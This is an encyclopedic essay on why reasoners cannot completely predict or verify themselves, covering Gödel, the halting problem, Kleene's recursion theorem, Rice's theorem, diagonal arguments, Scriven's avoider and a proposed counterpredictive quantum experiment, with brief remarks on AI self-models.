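# Logical and computational limits on complete self-prediction

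## What would complete self-prediction be?

Complete self-prediction is the ability of a reasoner, such as a computer program or an idealised mathematical agent, to work out its own output correctly for every possible input before producing it. Theorems of logic and computer science show that no reasoner above a fairly modest level of expressive power can do this. Closely related theorems show that such a reasoner cannot prove, by its own rules, that all of its reasoning is sound. These theorems do not rule out partial self-knowledge, and researchers disagree about how much of it a capable reasoner can have or needs.

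The subject grew out of work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic in it can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and cannot prove its own consistency. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Karl Popper brought the question into physics in 1950, as part of his case against the idea that a calculator could in principle work out the whole future of the universe. The London Review of Books, in its review of his later book *The Open Universe*, singles out his argument that no calculator can predict its own future as reasonable. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a formula that expresses its own provability is provable. Löb answered him in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) with a theorem that also limits how far a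 system of proof can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

Artificial intelligence researchers care about self-prediction partly because some of them think strong reasoning needs an accurate self-model, meaning information that a reasoner holds and uses about itself, such as its code, resources, abilities or future outputs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation, and they say current language models have at most "quasi-introspection". *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says, more cautiously, that a self-model, in the sense of representing oneself as a subject with a past and a future, "may be structurally required" for some forms of general intelligence, and that behaviour alone cannot settle whether current systems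 have one. Other researchers would rather leave the self-model out. The essay *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me", in the hope that it would never try to manipulate anyone. One commenter replied that a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, and doubted that anyone knows how to build the proposed system. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would also have no built-in situational awareness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a newer account of that design, lets the system forecast the effects of its own answers but keeps those effects out of its training.

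### Programs and proofs

The usual way to make the question exact is to model a reasoner as a program R that takes an input x and produces an output R(x). For example, x might be a chess position and R(x) a move, or x a question and R(x) an answer. The model also covers reasoners that use random numbers, provided x includes them.

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without insight. The standard idealised machine is the Turing machine, a head that moves along an unlimited tape of cells and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each instruction applies to one combination of the head's current state and the symbol under it, and specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The machine halts when no instruction applies, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. Norton, in *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, gives a three-line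 program that adds 4 and 3 by turning a row of four A's, a blank and three more A's into an unbroken row of seven. He also gives a two-line program that never halts because the head keeps stepping right and then left.

These simple machines can compute exactly the same things as every other general scheme of mechanical computation that anyone has devised. Real computers can compute less because their memory and running time are limited. A program is a finite piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself.

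The corresponding notion for reasoning by proof is a formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference such that a machine can check whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction on the natural numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system may prove falsehoods as long as they do not contradict one another.

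### Describing, predicting and verifying oneself

Saying that a machine "understands itself" can mean at least three things. In self-description, a program has its own complete code. In self-prediction, it works out what its output will be before producing it. In self-verification, it proves that all its outputs have some property, such as being true.

A reasoner can have one of these without the others. For example, it can have a complete description of a program without knowing what the program will output. A few lines of code can try positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and print the first combination for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Whether such a program would ever print anything was an open question for more than three centuries. Andrew Wiles settled it in the 1990s by proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the program would never print anything.

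Predicting a program's behavior is also different from verifying it. A programmer can prove from a chess program's code that every move it makes will be legal without knowing which move it will make next. A fortune-telling program that always gives the same answer is perfectly predictable, but its answer may be false. Zhang and colleagues make similar distinctions, ranking the ability to simulate oneself above self-copying and below self-proof, which Löb's theorem rules out.

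### How a program can obtain its own code

Self-description looks paradoxical at first. To write a program that outputs its own description one would apparently have to know the description, and hence the program, in advance, a worry that *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* raises and then answers. Storing a copy of the program inside the program seems only to make things worse, since the copy would need a copy inside it, and so on. Yet this single line of Python prints itself exactly:

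```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half of the line stores a string under the name c. The second half prints that string after two substitutions. Python replaces the marker %r with a quoted copy of the value to the right of the % operator, which here is c again, and reduces the doubled %% to a single %. The output is the original line, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

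The program avoids the regress by using the string twice, once as a template for the text to print and once as the material that fills the gap in the template. The string therefore does not have to contain itself.

John von Neumann had found the same solution in the late 1940s, for machines that build machines. In his design, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a constructor reads a blueprint and assembles what it describes, while a copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it. A controller runs the copier, then the constructor, and finally attaches the copied blueprint to the new machine. The blueprint describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but it doesn't have to describe itself because the copier duplicates it directly.

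A program that only prints its code is a curiosity. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 is far more general. Let Q be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, the text of a program p and an ordinary input x. Kleene proved that there is then a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = Q(e, x),

where, if one side runs for ever, so does the other. In plain words, whatever one might want to compute from a program's text together with an input, some program computes it from its own text. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) states the result even more briefly: every procedure might as well use its own source code.

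The proof repeats the trick of the quine:

1. For any program a, let s(a) be the text of a program that, given x, runs a on the pair (a, x). Producing s(a) from a is simple text editing.
2. Let d be the program that, given a pair (a, x), first writes out s(a) and then computes Q(s(a), x).
3. Let e be s(d). By the definition of s, running e on x means running d on the pair (d, x). By the definition of d, that means computing Q(s(d), x), which is Q(e, x).

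If Q returns the program text, e is a quine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives two more examples. One program prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. The other computes factorials in a language without built-in recursion. It obtains its own text and runs an interpreter on that text with the next smaller number as input.

A proof about programs can therefore include the step "let the program obtain its own code." The theorem shows that such a program could be built, but does not mean that any existing system has access to its own workings. Zhang and colleagues, whose whole construction relies on the theorem, state explicitly that it does not establish introspection in any particular language model.

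### Three conditions

Now suppose that R contains a routine P whose task is to predict R. For the self-prediction to be complete, P has to meet three conditions:

- *Correctness.* Whenever P gives an answer for an input x, the answer is R(x). If R would run for ever on x, the right answer is "no output".
- *Always answering.* P gives an answer for every x, after finitely many steps.
- *Timeliness.* The answer arrives before R has produced R(x), early enough for R to use it.

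Norton requires any algorithm to give the right answer, and no wrong ones, in finitely many steps. This is close to requiring that it be correct and always answer. To count as a prediction, the answer must also be timely.

Any two of these conditions are easy to meet together. For example, if R halts on every input, anyone can meet the conditions of correctness and always answering by running R to see what it outputs. But for R itself, the answer then arrives with the output, too late to be of use. R can't get the answer earlier by fully simulating itself on the same input, because the simulated R would reach the same point and start its own simulation, and so on without end. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* acknowledges that the system it proposes could not reason about itself perfectly, because simulating itself would lead to an infinite regress.

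A time limit can stop the regress. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to obtain a program that simulates its own code for at most T steps. They call this construction "introspection," a name borrowed from the logician Nigel Cutland. But a step-by-step simulation takes at least one step for every step it simulates. By the time the program has simulated the first T steps of its current run, it has already taken at least T steps, so the simulation covers only its past. The construction is more useful for hypothetical inputs. If the program would finish within T steps on some other input, the simulation shows what its output would be for that input.

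Always answering and timeliness are even easier to achieve, since a guess meets both requirements. For example, R can begin every run by predicting that it will answer "yes". This guess may be right rarely or nearly always, depending on R, but it is not guaranteed to be right.

P can be both correct and timely if it gives no answer when it cannot determine the output. Suppose R keeps a log of its past inputs and outputs. When an input repeats, P looks up the earlier output, and the answer is both early and correct as long as R has not changed since. P gives no answer for new inputs. Never being wrong is not enough to make a routine a predictor, because a routine that never answers also meets that condition.

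The difficulty lies in meeting all three conditions at once, though this is easy for some programs. Let R be the program that prints 0 whatever its input. A routine P that returns 0 is then always correct, always answers and takes a single step. The same is true for any program whose outputs fit in a short table. Complete self-prediction is therefore possible in some cases, so every theorem that limits it needs an assumption about how expressive the reasoner is.

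Formal systems show the same dependence. Gödel's theorems apply to systems that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. They do not apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has only addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Presburger arithmetic is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language, and that a mechanical procedure can decide which. The theorems also do not apply to the standard theory of the real numbers, which does have multiplication, so the systems they exclude are not all trivial. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* contrasts FOR, a simple programming language that cannot express an interpreter for all its own programs, with WHILE, a richer language that can.

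For self-prediction, the assumption is that R can obtain its own code, run P as one of its steps, and let its output depend on what P returns. Kleene's theorem shows that R can obtain its own code, and any general-purpose language allows the other two. The program that always prints 0 can be predicted correctly because its output doesn't depend on anything. But if R's output can depend on the prediction, R can read the prediction and print something else.

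## Why can no program foresee every output?

No program can foresee every output, because a program could read a prediction of its own output and then output something else. The best-known version of this proof concerns whether a program will ever stop, which is a simpler question than what it will output.

### The halting theorem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program p and input x, whether p halts when it runs on x. The University of Strathclyde's *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, a page of course notes, lists four requirements for a program H that solves it. H must return "true" or "false" for every p and x, and never both. It may return "true" only if p halts on x, and "false" only if p does not. If H did not always have to answer, it could run p on x and return "true" if p halted.

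No program meets all four requirements. Suppose that H did. Then anyone could write the following program, which the course notes call "spoiler":

```
spoiler(p):
    if H(p, p) = true:
        loop forever
    else:
        return true
```

Spoiler takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. It then does the reverse. Now run spoiler on the text of spoiler:

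1. If H(spoiler, spoiler) is "true", spoiler enters the loop and never halts. H has given the wrong answer.
2. If H(spoiler, spoiler) is "false", spoiler returns at once and so halts. H has again given the wrong answer.

The other lines of spoiler are trivial to write, so the fault must lie with H. No such program exists.

The proof that no program can tell whether every program will halt is short. In a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program", Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but he forgot the details and was left with the uneasy feeling that it must be long or complicated. His own version uses a three-line routine that calls the halting tester with itself as input, loops if the answer is "true" and returns if it is "false".

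Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. But Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that neither the problem nor this proof is in that paper. Turing's machines run forever, printing the digits of a number. He did prove that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This is nearly the same result, because one can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it halts, and a test for printing would therefore also be a test for halting. Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

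### A program that contradicts its predictor

The same idea works for outputs, even when every program involved halts. Let P be any program that takes the text of a program and an input, always stops, and returns a prediction of the output. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program C that obtains its own code and does the following:

```
C(x):
    c = the text of C
    if P(c, x) = "yes":
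        return "no"
    else:
        return "yes"
```

C is a counterpredictive program, meaning it obtains a prediction of its own output, here from P, and then outputs something else. C outputs "no" if P returns "yes", and outputs "yes" if P returns anything else, such as "no", "maybe" or "no output". Every prediction P returns is therefore wrong.

For example, suppose that P simulates the given program for up to a million steps, reports the output if the program finishes by then, and otherwise defaults to "no". When C calls P on C's own code, the simulated C also calls P on that code, which starts another simulation, and so on. P reaches its limit before the simulated C finishes, so it returns "no" and C outputs "yes". If P defaulted to "yes" instead, the program built around it would output "no".

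C always halts, because P does, and anyone can find out what it outputs by running it. Scott Aaronson, whom Hamkins and Nenu quote, describes the halting proof as a formal version of an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because if you could determine what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else.

### What the argument proves

The argument shows that every predictor that always answers gets some program's output wrong, but that program can differ from one predictor to the next. For any single program and input, some predictor gives the right answer. On a given input, C outputs either "yes" or "no", so one of two trivial predictors is right about it: the one that always returns "yes" or the one that always returns "no". That predictor would still be useless for predicting most other programs.

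Someone who discovers C can therefore patch P to make a new predictor, P₂, that returns the correct answer for C and agrees with P about everything else. But P₂ also always answers, so there is a program C₂ that calls P₂ on its own code and outputs the opposite of what P₂ predicts. The exception for C doesn't cover C₂, which is a different program. Raising the limit on the simulation doesn't help either. A predictor with a high enough limit would simulate the original C to the end and get it right, but it would run out of steps on the program built in the same way to contradict it.

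A more general patch replaces the list of exceptions with a rule. Let P* check whether the program it is given has the form of C with some predictor Q inside. If so, P* runs Q on that program and returns the opposite of Q's prediction. This makes P* right about C, C₂ and every other program built this way around a predictor that always answers, except the one built around P* itself. To predict that program, P* must run itself on the same program, which requires another run, and so on without end, so it avoids a wrong prediction only by never answering.

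A given reasoner may still be predictable, since P may be right about every program that never uses it. The conclusion is stronger for a reasoner general enough to run any program it receives. Let U be a universal program, which takes a program p and an input x and runs p on x. Predicting U on every input would amount to predicting every program on every input. So every predictor that always answers is wrong about U on some input, even though U isn't designed to contradict any predictor. Hamkins and Nenu point out that, similarly, deciding which inputs make a universal machine halt is as hard as the general halting problem. Different predictors may still fail on different inputs to U.

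This unpredictability does not require randomness. Svozil explains in *Physical Unknowables* that every step of a system can follow from the one before by a computable rule even though no general method can foresee what the system will eventually do. The difficulty comes from questions about an unlimited future. Svozil notes in *Undecidability everywhere?* that if every computation had to be finite, a predictor could in principle find the answer by simulation, though perhaps too late.

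### A reasoner that contains its own predictor

Now suppose that P is part of the reasoner R. When R receives a yes/no question, P predicts R's answer, and R can read the prediction before answering. Suppose also that, for some question, R would give the opposite of whatever answer P predicts. One possibility is that P makes a mistake, as it does about C.

P can avoid the mistake by never returning an answer. *Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) describes an agent that falsifies every prediction about itself, and concludes that a predictor that is never wrong must run forever on this agent. If R waits for P to finish, R never answers either. The correct prediction would then be "no output", but P can't return it, because R would then give an answer. A better design would let P stop and report that it can't predict R's output. R could then answer in some other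 way without making P wrong.

The remaining possibility is that R cannot contradict the prediction. Its designers might withhold the prediction until R has answered, or R's code might use the prediction without ever reversing it. In the extreme case, R returns the prediction as its answer. P is then correct whatever it predicts, but only because its prediction determines R's answer.

So P can always answer and always be right only if R never contradicts it. A predictor may still be very accurate about R's answers to ordinary questions, because the proof produces errors only where R's answer depends on the prediction and contradicts it.

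### Rice's theorem

No general method can determine even less specific facts about a reasoner's output, such as whether it will ever answer "yes" to anything or whether two versions of its code always give the same answers. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that the same is true of almost every question about what programs compute.

A property of programs is *behavioural* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It is trivial if every program has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

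The usual proof turns any such test into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose that a program D could decide, for every program, whether it outputs "yes" on at least one input. To find out whether p halts on x, write this program and run D on its text:

```
q(y):
    run p on x and ignore the result
    return "yes"
```

If p halts on x, q outputs "yes" for every y; otherwise, q never outputs anything. D's answer about q would therefore reveal whether p halts on x, so D can't exist. D never has to run q, which may run forever.

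For other properties, we change the last line of q. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. We pick a program g that has it and replace the last line with "return g(y)". Then q behaves exactly like g if p halts on x, and outputs nothing if it doesn't. If programs with no output do have the property, the same argument works for its negation.

*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives a proof closer to the construction of C. A program obtains its own code and runs the supposed test on it. If the test reports that the program has the property, the program then behaves like one that lacks it, and vice versa.

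Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program works internally. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the example of whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. A program can decide this because a machine that stays within 500 cells has only finitely many possible configurations, so it must eventually halt or repeat one. If it repeats one, it will loop for ever. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving a behavioural property of one particular program, such as that a chess program only makes legal moves.

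### The common pattern

*Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 1969, reprinted 2006) showed that famous arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski are all cases of one theorem. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the theorem without category theory and includes the halting problem as another case.

The pattern is easiest to see in a table. Suppose that p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are programs that answer "yes" or "no", and that their inputs are the texts of the same programs:

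| | Input p₁ | Input p₂ | Input p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of p₁ | **yes** | no | no |
| Output of p₂ | yes | **no** | yes |
| Output of p₃ | no | yes | **yes** |

The diagonal begins "yes, no, yes". Reversing each entry gives a new row that begins "no, yes, no". This row can't be in the table, because it differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on.

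The same argument applies to prediction if the table covers all programs and contains P's predictions instead of the actual outputs. Because P always returns a prediction, a program can compute the reversed diagonal. That program also has a row in the table, and P's prediction is wrong where that row crosses the diagonal.

In general, let T be a set of descriptions and Y a set of outputs. Let f(s, t) be the output that description t assigns to input s. Suppose there is an operation α on outputs that leaves none of them unchanged, so that α(y) is never equal to y. Define a new function by

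g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

If some description t₀ in T captured g, then f(s, t₀) would equal g(s) for every s. Taking s to be t₀ gives

f(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)),

which is impossible because α changes every output. So no description in T captures g.

For yes/no outputs, α is NOT. Adding "unsure" as a third output makes no difference, since α can turn "yes" into "no" and turn both "no" and "unsure" into "yes". Any set with at least two members has an operation that changes every member, but a set with only one doesn't, which is why a program that always prints 0 can be predicted without contradiction. The reasoner must also be able to carry out the operation. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* notes that fewer operations are available when outputs have extra structure and only operations that preserve it are allowed. If each of those operations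 leaves some output unchanged, the proof no longer works.

The argument requires few other assumptions. Lawvere noted that it works in any setting where one can form pairs. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) weakens this requirement to a suitable way of copying something, as in f(t, t). *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) also does without the usual logical rules for discarding and reordering assumptions. So a different programming language or kind of computer would still have this limit if it allowed copying, evaluation and reversal.

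### A counterpredictive experiment

In August 2026, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues turned the construction of C into a design for a laboratory experiment in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*. Quantum devices depend on classical electronics that choose control settings, often while an experiment is running. The electronics may include software that predicts or checks what the device will do. In the paper, a predictor A receives a complete description of an experiment and must forecast, before a fixed deadline, the first bit that the experiment will record.

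For any such program A, the paper gives a procedure that constructs an experiment whose outcome A predicts incorrectly. The experiment's controller obtains the experiment's description, runs A on it and gets a forecast b, which is 0 or 1. It then makes the device record 1 − b. The theorem applies wherever a controller can do all this within a single run.

The simplest proposed device is a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits a single photon's path in two and then recombines the two paths. In the ideal case, a phase shift of 0 in one arm sends the photon to one detector, and a shift of π sends it to the other. The controller applies whichever shift makes the forecast wrong. The paper also describes a version that runs as an error-corrected quantum circuit.

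In theory, the construction needs only modest resources. If A's code is k bits long, the self-referential control program needs at most k bits plus a constant that is the same for every predictor. Its running time is A's time limit plus an overhead that grows polynomially with k. If A's time limit is also polynomial, so is the size of the circuit, though error correction multiplies the number of physical qubits. The interferometer's timing is more awkward, because the photon must still be in transit when A has finished and the phase shifter has settled. If A took a millisecond, the photon would need a delay line of roughly 200 kilometres of optical fibre.

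Nobody ran either version in a laboratory, and the paper reports no new data. An experiment would mainly test the hardware. Wani and colleagues attribute the contradiction to self-reference rather than to quantum mechanics, and say that classical reversible computing would be enough in principle. They also argue that choosing the forecast at random doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the controller reads the bit that A produced in that run and reverses it. But they stress that this is a worst case, and that a predictor that fails on the experiment built to contradict it may still be accurate on the vast majority of ordinary ones.

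They propose restricting the controller to what they call a "Gödel-safe" architecture. Within a run, no information may flow from the description of the experiment, through the predictor, to a setting that affects the recorded bit. The controller can still respond to measurements, and it can save the forecast in a log or use it to configure later runs. Existing real-time decoders for quantum error correction already satisfy this condition, because they process measurement data without access to the description of the protocol they belong to. Future decoders would have to give up some flexibility, such as inspecting their own queue of instructions and rescheduling work during a run. Wani and colleagues compare this to the way compilers restrict the form of programs to guarantee certain properties. The restriction only removes the contradiction, and someone would still have to build an accurate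 predictor.

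## Does it matter who sees the prediction?

The "Gödel-safe" restriction protects a forecast by keeping it from the controller that could falsify it. This helps only if the problem comes from the forecast reaching the system it describes. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, with some holding that a prediction of the same event could be perfectly accurate if kept secret, and others that the prediction fails no matter who sees it.

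### Popper's calculating machine

Classical physics is usually taken to be deterministic, meaning that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the whole present state and could calculate the whole future from it. In a two-part article of 1950, Popper replaced this intelligence with a physical calculating machine and argued that the machine could not predict its own future states.

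Rummens and Cuypers (2009) summarise Popper's reasons in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. He argued that a machine cannot describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself to predict accurately. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can at least contain its complete code. But a physical machine would also need an up-to-date record of its own state, and writing the record changes the state. Popper also used Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency to suggest that a machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the machine's answers easy to predict by having it print an error message in response to every mathematical question. They add that Popper seems not to have been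 fully convinced by his own arguments.

Another of Popper's points has held up better. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), Popper noticed that once a system has information about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The two then form a single system, and the predictor would have to predict itself.

### Scriven's avoider

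Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from predictions that defeat themselves, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. Keeping forecasts secret would solve this if publication were the only problem, but Scriven argued that secrecy is sometimes useless because the person being predicted can work out the prediction without being told.

His predictor has some body of information about a person, whom later authors call the avoider, and tries to infer which of two or more alternatives the avoider will choose. Scriven assumes three things:

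- The avoider chooses rationally.
- The avoider cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which alternative he ends up with.
- The avoider knows what information the predictor has, and can calculate whatever follows from it about his choice before he has to choose.

Suppose the information implied that the avoider would choose *a*. The predictor would predict *a*, but the avoider would work out that prediction and choose something else. So the information either is partly false or implies no prediction. Scriven concluded that such a choice differs from one that a forecaster can predict but must keep secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He thought the argument applied equally to a suitably programmed computer.

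Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the objection that a sufficiently well-informed predictor would leave the avoider no choice. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have to announce "left" or "right", and a random guess has an even chance of matching that announcement. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched what the omniscient predictor would have announced is below one in a thousand. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Scriven could defy any *announced* prediction. It doesn't test whether he could calculate a secret prediction, which he would have to do before he could defy it.

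### The hidden premise

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), based their reply on how much work that calculation takes. They accepted much of Scriven's argument, including the claim that it doesn't help the predictor to reverse his answer because he knows the avoider is contrary. However many times he reverses it, the avoider duplicates the final version and does the opposite.

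Lewis and Richardson argue that a failed prediction is only interesting if the predictor did everything that is possible in principle. He must therefore have perfect data, perfect knowledge of the laws, and perfect reliability, and do enough calculation to finish. The avoider must meet the same requirements to duplicate the prediction. Both can have perfect knowledge, but the amount of calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the avoider does, and vice versa. Their objection is that Scriven took for granted that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. They call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

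They illustrate it with two diagrams. The horizontal axis shows how much calculation the avoider can do, and the vertical axis shows how much the predictor can do. One boundary marks off the points at which the predictor finishes, and another the points at which the avoider finishes. When the premise is true, the two regions overlap in the upper right, so both parties finish if both can do enough calculation. When it is false, the regions never overlap, however much calculation the two can do.

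A simple case shows how the regions could fail to overlap. Suppose that the predictor needs at least one more step than the avoider takes, and the avoider needs at least one more step than the predictor takes. If they can take p and a steps respectively, both finish only if

p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1,

which no pair of numbers satisfies. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, he can only guess, and an avoider who duplicates the guess will make it wrong.

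According to Lewis and Richardson, ordinary language hides the premise. "Both can do enough calculation to finish" may mean that the predictor can do enough against any given avoider, and the avoider can do enough against any given predictor. It may also mean that both can do enough against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- For every predictor, there is an avoider whom that predictor cannot predict.
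- There is an avoider whom no predictor can predict.

Lewis and Richardson accept that Scriven's reasoning supports the claim that every predictor has an avoider. They deny that it produces a single avoider who beats every predictor, which Scriven needs for "essential" unpredictability. The diagonal argument about programs has the same limitation, since no single counterpredictive program defeats every predictor. Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem because each increase in knowledge makes new predictions possible and leaves new ones impossible. That comparison fits the weaker claim, that every predictor has an avoider, better than the claim he wanted to establish.

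Scriven might reply by letting the avoider calculate for as long as necessary before he chooses. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor may then do the same, so each stops only when finished. If one finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson do not grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

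They say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and in a deterministic world there is a good reason to reject it. A predictor who has perfect data and finishes calculating without error must be right. If the avoider also finished, the predictor would be wrong, so the two can't both finish.

### A prediction that the device can read

If the predictor has to reveal its prediction, the argument changes, because a single avoider can then beat every predictor and Scriven's stronger claim is true without the Compatibility Premise. In an example Takács adapts from the philosopher Richard Holton, a superintelligent computer must predict which of two bulbs, red or blue, will light at noon, and must press the button of that colour at 11:59. A small circuit detects which button the computer has pressed and lights the other bulb. The circuit needs only enough time to reverse one signal. It doesn't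 have to model any physics or simulate the computer, so a more powerful computer would do no better.

Rummens and Cuypers defend this version. They write P for the prediction and A for the action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor must make P = A. If the device reads P and does the opposite, A = not-P, so the predictor would need P = not-P.

The whole process is deterministic. Suppose that the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then the device will output 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But the predictor can't correctly print 1, because the device would then output 0. An observer outside the universe can correctly predict 1, because their prediction P* is not an event within it. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish external predictability, which they think determinism guarantees, from embedded predictability, which it does not. The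 laws and the initial state already fix both the embedded prediction P and the device's output A, so the further requirement that P = A may not be met. They don't fix P*, so the external observer can set it equal to A.

Even so, embedded prediction often succeeds. If the device did whatever it read, any prediction it was shown would come true. Some public forecasts stay accurate because the forecaster has allowed for the effect of publishing them. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's orbit because their calculations have a negligible gravitational effect on the planet.

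Rummens and Cuypers also criticise Lewis and Richardson for treating the paradox as a race between two calculators. Fixing a time for the prediction, with a gap before the action, does end the race if the device can read the prediction, but Lewis and Richardson were discussing an avoider who has to calculate it. Rummens and Cuypers regard this difference as insignificant because A depends on P either way. However, when the avoider has to calculate P, A depends on P only if the avoider has the resources to do so, which Lewis and Richardson questioned.

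### Physics or computation?

Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a predictor inside a deterministic universe could not foretell everything because the information it needs is never available in time. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only with the added claim that the list is complete, because an unlisted body could always exert a further force. A predictor can collect facts forever without learning that its list is complete.

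In special relativity, the limit comes from the speed of light. An event can affect what happens at a given place and time only if light from it could have arrived by then. If the device acts one second after the prediction, influences that could not have reached the predictor in time can arrive during that second from a shell of space about 300,000 kilometres thick. The complete set of causes of the action is therefore available only when the device acts.

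In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that this explains too little. A predictor that cannot know the missing facts might still guess them correctly, calculate without error, and make a prediction that the device then falsifies. Dorst also imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant might be able to survey all of it. He prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later dropped, in which laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. Those events include the falsified prediction, so the predictor must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst says this explanation works only if the future does not yet exist.

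Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, doubt that the paradox needs explaining. They compare it to someone saying, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this you won't have them." That sentence is incoherent whatever the laws of physics are. They seem right about the contradiction, but Ismael's argument is better read as answering a separate question about how much any inhabitant of a universe could find out.

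Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's theorem about computation. In Takács's account of his argument, a predictor will fail if the system it is predicting can run the same algorithm, because the system can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. This holds even if the predictor is disembodied, exists outside the universe and reveals nothing. Rummens replied in 2024 that the argument is a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents.

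Rummens and Cuypers disagree with Gijsbers partly about what an external predictor is. Rummens and Cuypers define it as having the right answer, which exists because the system is deterministic. Gijsbers asks how the predictor gets that answer. If it uses an algorithm, the device might be able to run the same algorithm. This again raises Lewis and Richardson's question about resources. A device with a fixed amount of memory and time cannot run every algorithm, so an outsider with a much larger computer may predict it without difficulty. Gijsbers's argument is strongest against a method meant to work for every system, including systems large enough to run it.

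### Does determinism contradict itself?

Takács makes the stronger claim that "scientific determinism" is self-contradictory, because it implies that a physical predictor could foretell every event, including its own decisions. Her main example is a man called Peter, whose brain works as mechanically as a computer. He uses the laws and the state of his brain to calculate what he will decide later, then reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date. If he recalculates to include that change, reading the new result changes his brain again.

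The example shows that Peter cannot count on his prediction remaining true, but not that it must become false. If he reads that he will help a neighbour and sees no reason not to, reading the prediction changes his brain but not his decision. Takács's further claim that no deterministic system can ever be predicted can't be right, since anyone can predict a program that always prints 0.

Her conclusion about determinism depends on defining scientific determinism as equivalent to predictability, which she acknowledges is a stronger doctrine than determinism alone. She has good grounds for rejecting determinism in that sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* warns that philosophers have tended to confuse determinism with predictability. Counterpredictive programs and the light-bulb circuit are themselves deterministic, so they refute the idea that a deterministic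 world must contain a perfect predictor, but not determinism itself.

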